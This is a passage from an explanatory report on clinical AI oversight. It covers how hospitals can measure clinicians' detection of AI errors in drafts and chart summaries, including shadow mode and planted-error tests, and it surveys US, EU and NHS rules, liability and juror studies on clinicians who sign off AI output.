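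Ratings come from a small and unusual group of users. About 5% of ChatEHR users gave feedback. During Scout's pilot, users rated 4.2% of interactions, and 62.5% of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Gao and colleagues found that users often gave low ratings to report a fault, so the average mixes satisfaction with error reports. Reading the comments behind low ratings is more useful than tracking the average.

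Complaints are better for finding faults than for counting them. One detailed report about a wrong dose can justify searching the whole log. But complaints may rise just because the hospital has added a report button, as Duke did, and people don't report errors they haven't noticed. Scout's dose errors looked plausible enough that many clinicians would probably not have reported them.

Override rates can be high because most alerts are false, so a sudden change in the rate is more informative than the rate itself. If overrides of one drug warning jump from 60% to 90% in a week, someone may have changed the rule that triggers it.

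Any of these measures becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. Teaching slides by Liao and Chen (2026) at the University of Wisconsin list "metric gaming" as a common pitfall. Penda's "left in red" rate had this weakness when clinicians knew Penda was ranking them. Developers can also improve a score without improving the summaries. In Ahmad and colleagues' evaluation, longer summaries tended to score higher for completeness and helpfulness but not for faithfulness, so a company that tuned its prompt to raise the first two scores might just produce longer text.

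### Why few edits can mean two things

A hospital cannot work out the error rate or the detection rate from edit counts alone, though edits are the most tempting measure because the software can count them automatically. Even if the hospital counts only edits that correct an error, it sees only the share of drafts that clinicians correct, which is e × d, the error rate times the detection rate. The rates in each row of the table would lead to corrections in 2% of drafts.

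| Drafts with an error | Share of errors caught | Drafts corrected | Faulty drafts left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 18% |

The first row describes a hospital with good drafts and perfect review, while the last describes one with poor drafts that clinicians hardly check. A manager who looked only at edits could not tell the two hospitals apart. Similarly, a fall in corrections from 4% to 2% could mean that the tool has improved or that clinicians are checking less carefully. To find out which, the hospital has to measure e or d separately.

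### Shadow mode

When a tool runs in shadow mode, as Penda's did, experts can check a sample of its output against the records and estimate how many unedited drafts contain errors. This is especially useful when changing models, because the hospital can run the new version in the background for a few weeks and compare it with the current one on the same patients.

Shadow mode can show whether clinicians would have acted the same way without the tool. Penda used it for this and found that its alerts were at first making almost no difference. Clinicians never see the drafts in shadow mode, so it cannot test whether they catch errors.

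Hiding the output can also put patients at risk. In Penda's shadow-mode group, nobody saw the red alerts for a patient with chest pain who later died. A hospital that uses shadow mode should decide in advance whether someone will review the most serious warnings, even though reviewing them makes the comparison less clean.

### Planted errors

A hospital can measure how often clinicians catch errors by planting known errors in a few AI-generated drafts and counting how many of them are corrected. Airport security services do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

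Suppose a clinic produces 10,000 draft replies a month and clinicians correct an error in 2% of them. The clinic also plants 50 errors and clinicians catch 20, which suggests a detection rate of about 40%. If the real errors are about as hard to spot, about 5% of drafts contain an error and 3%, or 300 a month, still contain one after review. With only 50 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, so the number of faulty replies after review could be anywhere from about 170 to 510 a month. This estimate is rough, but it is much more useful than the 2% correction rate alone.

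Errors planted to test clinicians have to resemble real ones. If the clinic plants only obvious fabrications when most real errors are omissions, clinicians will seem more careful than they are. The clinic can avoid this by copying errors from past audits in the same proportions. It should also plant them rarely, since clinicians who keep finding errors may check more carefully than usual.

Medical researchers have planted errors mainly in simulations, such as the portal message study by Biro and colleagues. The closest example from ordinary care is the breast screening study by Karla Evans and colleagues. There seems to be no published case of a hospital planting errors in AI drafts during routine care, so the practical effects of doing so are uncertain.

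The main danger is that a planted error could reach a patient. For draft replies, the software could hold each test message when the clinician presses "send", reveal the error, and release only a corrected version. The hospital should tell clinicians that it runs these tests, but not when, and should use the results to judge the review process rather than to discipline individuals. Otherwise, clinicians may spend their time trying to spot the tests, or object to them altogether.

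Chart summaries have no such safe point, because a physician can act on one as soon as she reads it. If a hospital removed the naproxen warning from Mrs Pritchard's summary as a test, her physician might tell her to keep taking the drug before anyone could step in. Testing physicians with invented patients in a training copy of the EHR would be safer, although they may be more careful there than in a busy clinic. For real patients, a second clinician could review a random sample of summaries against the chart soon after the visit and ask whether any missing fact affected the patient's care.

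## Legal responsibility for reviewed AI output

If a review of that kind found that Mrs Pritchard had bled again after her physician renewed the naproxen, she might have a legal claim. Her physician prescribed the drug, her clinic bought the summary tool, an EHR vendor built it, and another company may have trained the model behind it. In the United States, she would most likely sue the physician and the clinic, because courts have long experience with malpractice claims against both and very little with claims about AI.

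### What a signature commits a clinician to

Medicare requires the person responsible for a hospital service to authenticate the entries about it in the patient's record. A physician who signs an AI-drafted note adopts it as her own statement. If the note describes a normal abdominal examination that never took place, she has signed a false record, even though a model generated the finding.

A physician who signs an AI-generated summary is not automatically liable for any harm that results. A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the clinician gave worse care than a reasonably careful colleague would have given in the same circumstances, and that this caused the injury. In theory, a physician is not negligent if she misses an error that no careful reviewer would have caught. But if a discharge letter in the record would have revealed the error, the patient's lawyer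 can show that the letter was two clicks away, and jurors who already know what it said may find it hard to imagine not opening it.

Nobody can yet say how much of the chart a careful physician has to read when checking an AI summary. The answer depends partly on what other physicians do. If most of them come to rely on summaries without opening letters from outside providers, a physician who does the same will find it easier to defend herself, although courts sometimes find a common practice negligent.

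A physician does not usually sign a chart summary, but she is still responsible for the prescription she writes after reading one. If the tool does not store its summaries, as at UCLA, she might struggle to prove that the one she read left out a warning. A good log of summaries can therefore protect clinicians as well as patients.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, issued guidance on AI in 2024. The guidance holds physicians responsible for how they use AI and expects them to be able to give reasons for following or rejecting its advice. This expectation is fair for alerts but poorly suited to omissions from a summary, because a physician cannot have a reason for accepting a gap she did not notice.

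### The clinic, the vendor and the model developer

Mrs Pritchard could also try to hold the other parties responsible, but each claim has its own difficulty.

| Party | What she might allege | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Renewed naproxen without opening the discharge letter | She has to show that a careful physician would have opened it |
| Clinic | Answers for its employee's negligence, or chose, set up or monitored the tool badly | For the second allegation, she needs evidence of how the tool performed, which may not exist |
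| EHR vendor | Designed software that hid which records it had read | US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and the contract may pass the cost back to the clinic |
| Model developer | Supplied a model that drops vital warnings | The vendor wrote the prompt and chose the records, so the fault is hard to trace to the model |

*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) looks for guidance in court decisions about injuries involving software. Few of these decisions concerned AI, so the analysis relies largely on cases about older kinds of software. The paper advises hospitals to judge a tool's legal risk partly by how likely a person is to catch its errors before they cause harm. It also urges hospitals to negotiate contract terms, since vendors often try to disclaim liability or have the buyer cover it.

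Contracts between software vendors and health care providers can decide who pays, even when the patient never learns about them. A large hospital may persuade a vendor to accept responsibility for defects in its software, but a family practice probably has to accept the standard terms.

### When software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Before selling a device that carries much risk, a manufacturer normally has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. The agency explains how it interprets that exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on 29 January. To stay outside the definition, software has to meet all of these conditions:

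- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory equipment and monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

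The last condition is the closest that US device law comes to a test of human oversight. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing the information it needs, and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also give the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. Developers may use other methods, since the guidance is not binding.

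In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's latest mammogram report and lists options for follow-up. The decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to study the evidence. The FDA still counts the software as a device because the clinician cannot tell what information it considered, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

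A developer can pass this test by making review possible. The FDA does not ask how many clinicians carry out the review or how many errors they find, although it notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. Yet the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues missed most of the errors in drafts they could read in full. The FDA discusses automation bias mainly as a reason to be stricter about urgent decisions, where clinicians have too little time to consider other information.

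A chart summary can probably stay outside the definition. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can qualify. Mrs Pritchard's summary would probably qualify if her physician could see which records the software had read and open the source of each statement. But the FDA also expects recommendations to be based on inputs that omit no material information. A tool that recommended treatment without the other hospital's letter, and didn't indicate that the letter was missing, would be harder to defend. None of the FDA's examples describes an LLM that condenses a whole chart.

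**An urgency flag** is harder to classify. The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the condition on independent review. It would not normally take action against a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would if the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours. By that logic, a label meaning "may need care today" on Mrs Pritchard's chat is probably a device function, while one meaning "answer this week" may not be. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the agency has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical, so vendors have to guess.

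A sepsis alert is a medical device. The FDA's examples of device software include programs that analyse a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raise an alarm. But the agency has not necessarily reviewed the alert a hospital uses. It first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis in April 2024, years after hundreds of hospitals had begun using Epic's sepsis model.

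The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so it would not cover the chatbot that told Mrs Pritchard about iron tablets. The FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients a device, though under other policies it chooses not to regulate some low-risk products. A developer may therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to have its chatbot collect a history and leave all advice to a clinician.

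The FDA's regulatory distinction makes sense for sepsis alerts, where a nurse has no time to study an algorithm. But it also leaves clinicians largely responsible for checking the chart summaries they read, even though they have the least chance of noticing what is missing.

### Federal transparency and user-testing rules

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), also called ASTP for a time, certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals and clinicians need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having it, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

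From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, which ONC calls source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it. Users had to be able to open a plain-language description on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

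In December 2025, the office proposed to remove both requirements (ASTP/ONC, 2025). It said developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. The office had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a source attribute, or that the requirement had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. It had once predicted that better sepsis models would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed that the expected benefits were not appearing. It also considered the rules unfair because they applied to certified EHR vendors but not to other companies selling similar AI, and it argued that removing them would encourage innovation.

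The lack of public evidence is a fairly weak argument, because the requirement was less than a year old and vendors and hospitals would normally keep records of who opened a label in private logs. The office also found no improvement in how hospitals choose algorithms. That is a stronger objection, though a year is also a short time for those choices to improve.

Hospitals and doctors mostly wanted to keep the labels. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked for the criterion to stay as it was. The American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could undermine clinicians' trust and raise liability costs, according to HealthDay. Leigh Burchell of the EHR company Altera said that members of the vendors' trade group held many different views on the labels, but that the group thought companies should be open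 about the data their AI relies on.

Nonalgorithmic makes the best case for the labels by arguing that clinicians on a night shift were never their main readers. A hospital committee could use the labels to question a vendor before buying a tool and later compare the vendor's promises with the results. For example, a committee that read how Epic had defined sepsis for its first model might have questioned the definition before the alerts went live.

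The proposal also called for removing a requirement, dating from 2012, that vendors design certain functions around the people who use them, test them with users, and submit the results for publication. The office first chose eight functions that it thought posed the greatest risk to patients, including ordering drugs and warning of interactions. Raj Ratwani, a MedStar Health researcher who studies how people use technology, told HealthDay about physicians who try to order Tylenol and find 30 versions at different doses. He worried that removing the requirement would lead to more confusing records and more errors.

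ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34. ONC removed the source attributes and the risk management requirement. It kept the user-testing criterion only as an attestation, without the former provisions on final-stage testing and reporting. ONC will therefore accept a vendor's statement that it did the work, much as hospitals accept such statements from clinicians.

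The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of the changes while still studying the rule. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

Until then, a hospital that wants the information has to ask for it in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes at purchase and with every model update. Large hospital systems can probably insist on this, but a small practice may have little leverage, especially since two vendors held more than 70% of the hospital market in a 2022 study cited by HealthDay. According to Legal 500, ONC does not expect buyers to get lower prices in return, because it assumes developers will spend their savings on new technology.

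A federal nondiscrimination rule also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Without the labels, hospitals will have to do more of the work of finding out which tools use these factors.

### State laws that depend on review

California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

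California's law does not define "read and reviewed", set a minimum review time, or require the clinician to open the chart or edit the draft. A physician who reads a draft reply for ten seconds and presses "send" seems to meet the requirement, even if she misses a wrong dose. The patient then receives the error without the notice, which might have prompted the patient to ask a pharmacist. The chatbot's late-night reply to Mrs Pritchard would need the notice in California, because no clinician had seen it.

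In Texas, SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to help with a diagnosis or recommend treatment if they review all the records the AI creates in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI, whereas a clinic in California can review an AI-generated message instead of labelling it. The Texas approach seems safer because practitioners cannot avoid the warning by doing a hurried review.

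### The European Union's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act goes further than US law by requiring developers to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires developers to enable these people to remain aware of it.

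*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) notes that the Act sets this duty alongside others on accuracy, robustness and information for the organisations that use AI. A hospital that uses a high-risk system has its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that expected physicians to check a long summary in 20 seconds would have trouble arguing that it had met this duty.

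The Act's high-risk rules cover two main groups of clinical tools. The first is AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, which under EU device rules includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The second is systems for triaging emergency patients. A sepsis alert would almost certainly count as high-risk, and an urgency flag in an emergency department probably would too. The classification of a flag in a family practice's inbox would depend more on the purpose its developer states. The classification of a chart summary tool also depends on its stated purpose. A tool that suggests diagnoses is much more likely to be high-risk than one that only shortens notes, which may fall outside the rules.

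The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed these protections. The duties for listed uses such as emergency triage now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Even then, awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since training did not protect the physicians in the first Pakistani trial from wrong advice.

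The EU is also making it easier to sue software makers. Its revised product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A patient who proves that a defect in an AI tool injured her can claim compensation without showing that the manufacturer was careless. However, the manufacturer may well argue that the clinician who reviewed the output caused the harm.

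### NHS guidance on AI-written notes

In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England expects clinicians to check and correct a scribe's output before relying on it. The organisation that buys the tool also has to assess the risks to patients, train its staff, and monitor the tool in use. Suppliers have to meet a separate safety standard. NHS England advises that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to count as a medical device, whereas one that only transcribes speech may not.

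The guidance warns NHS organisations that they may still be liable for claims involving these products, and that the courts have settled few legal questions about AI. A patient harmed in an NHS hospital in England normally claims against the hospital trust, and a state-backed scheme pays any compensation. Being responsible for reviewed output therefore carries less financial risk for these doctors than for many in the United States, but they can still face questions from their employer or the General Medical Council, which licenses UK doctors.

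### How jurors judge clinicians who follow or reject AI

Courts have decided too few cases about clinical AI to show a pattern, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults read about a physician who chose a drug dose after seeing an AI's recommendation, and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the physician more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. They showed no similar preference for physicians who rejected an unusual dose and gave the standard one.

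*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,334 participants responded to a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, 50% sided with the patient if the AI had also missed it, compared with 73% if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. Participants were generally more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

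Both studies used short written scenarios. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Still, the results are unfavorable for a clinician who dismisses an alert that turns out to be correct. The trial will focus on that alert, even if she was right to dismiss most of the others. The hospital's figures on false alerts could help her explain her decision, which is another reason to collect them.

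A physician who knows how jurors think may also start to follow flags against her own judgement, because a needless test is easier to defend than an ignored warning. That would protect her but do her patients some harm, and it would worsen automation bias. Neither experiment involved an omission in a summary. In such a case, jurors might sympathise with a physician whom the software had misled, or they might ask why she had not read the chart.

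### Whether sign-off puts the blame in the right place

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about medicine, warning that clinicians may end up liable for a system's recommendations with little influence over how the system works.

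Mrs Pritchard's physician did not choose the summary tool or decide which records it would read. If she alone is held responsible for the mistake, the clinic and the vendor have less reason to fix the software, although only they can. The clinic may also conclude that the problem was one careless physician, when most of her colleagues would have missed the same thing.

The argument is stronger when clinicians cannot choose how long to spend on review. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, told HealthDay he worried that managers would schedule more patients because they expected AI notes to save time. He would then have to correct the notes in whatever time was left. Kaiser says it does not require clinicians to use AI. Clinicians who can turn the tool off have more control over its risks than those whose schedules depend on it.

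Defenders of clinician sign-off can accept much of the criticism of it and still want a named professional to take responsibility. An injured patient needs someone who can explain what happened. Clinicians can lose their licence, and they usually have insurance. They can also ask a patient what she takes for knee pain before the prescription goes out, which a vendor can't do. People would probably check AI drafts less if no specific person were responsible for them. A clinician's signature also doesn't prevent the patient from suing the clinic or the vendor as well.

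Some evidence suggests that human review can change results a great deal. *Nonalgorithmic* describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review, which means clinicians reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. Those reviewers had a specific decision to reconsider, whereas a physician reading a chart summary between appointments has a much vaguer task, with no indication of which sentences might be wrong.

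The defenders seem right that patients need a named professional, but this does not justify holding that person responsible for everything. It is fair to hold her responsible for an error that a reasonable check would have revealed, such as a digest that contradicts a short transcript on the same screen. The clinic should be responsible for the time and training it gives her, and the vendor for software that does not show which records it has read. Malpractice law could produce roughly this result, since its standard is what was reasonable in the circumstances. But a court can consider those circumstances only if someone has recorded what the software read, what appeared on the screen, and how often other physicians catch the same error.

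Mukundan and colleagues propose that before an institution relies on an AI's output for an important decision, it should set out the evidence that supports that use and what it would do if the evidence turned out to be inadequate. A clinic that had to explain in writing why it expected physicians to notice a missing naproxen warning would have very little evidence to cite.
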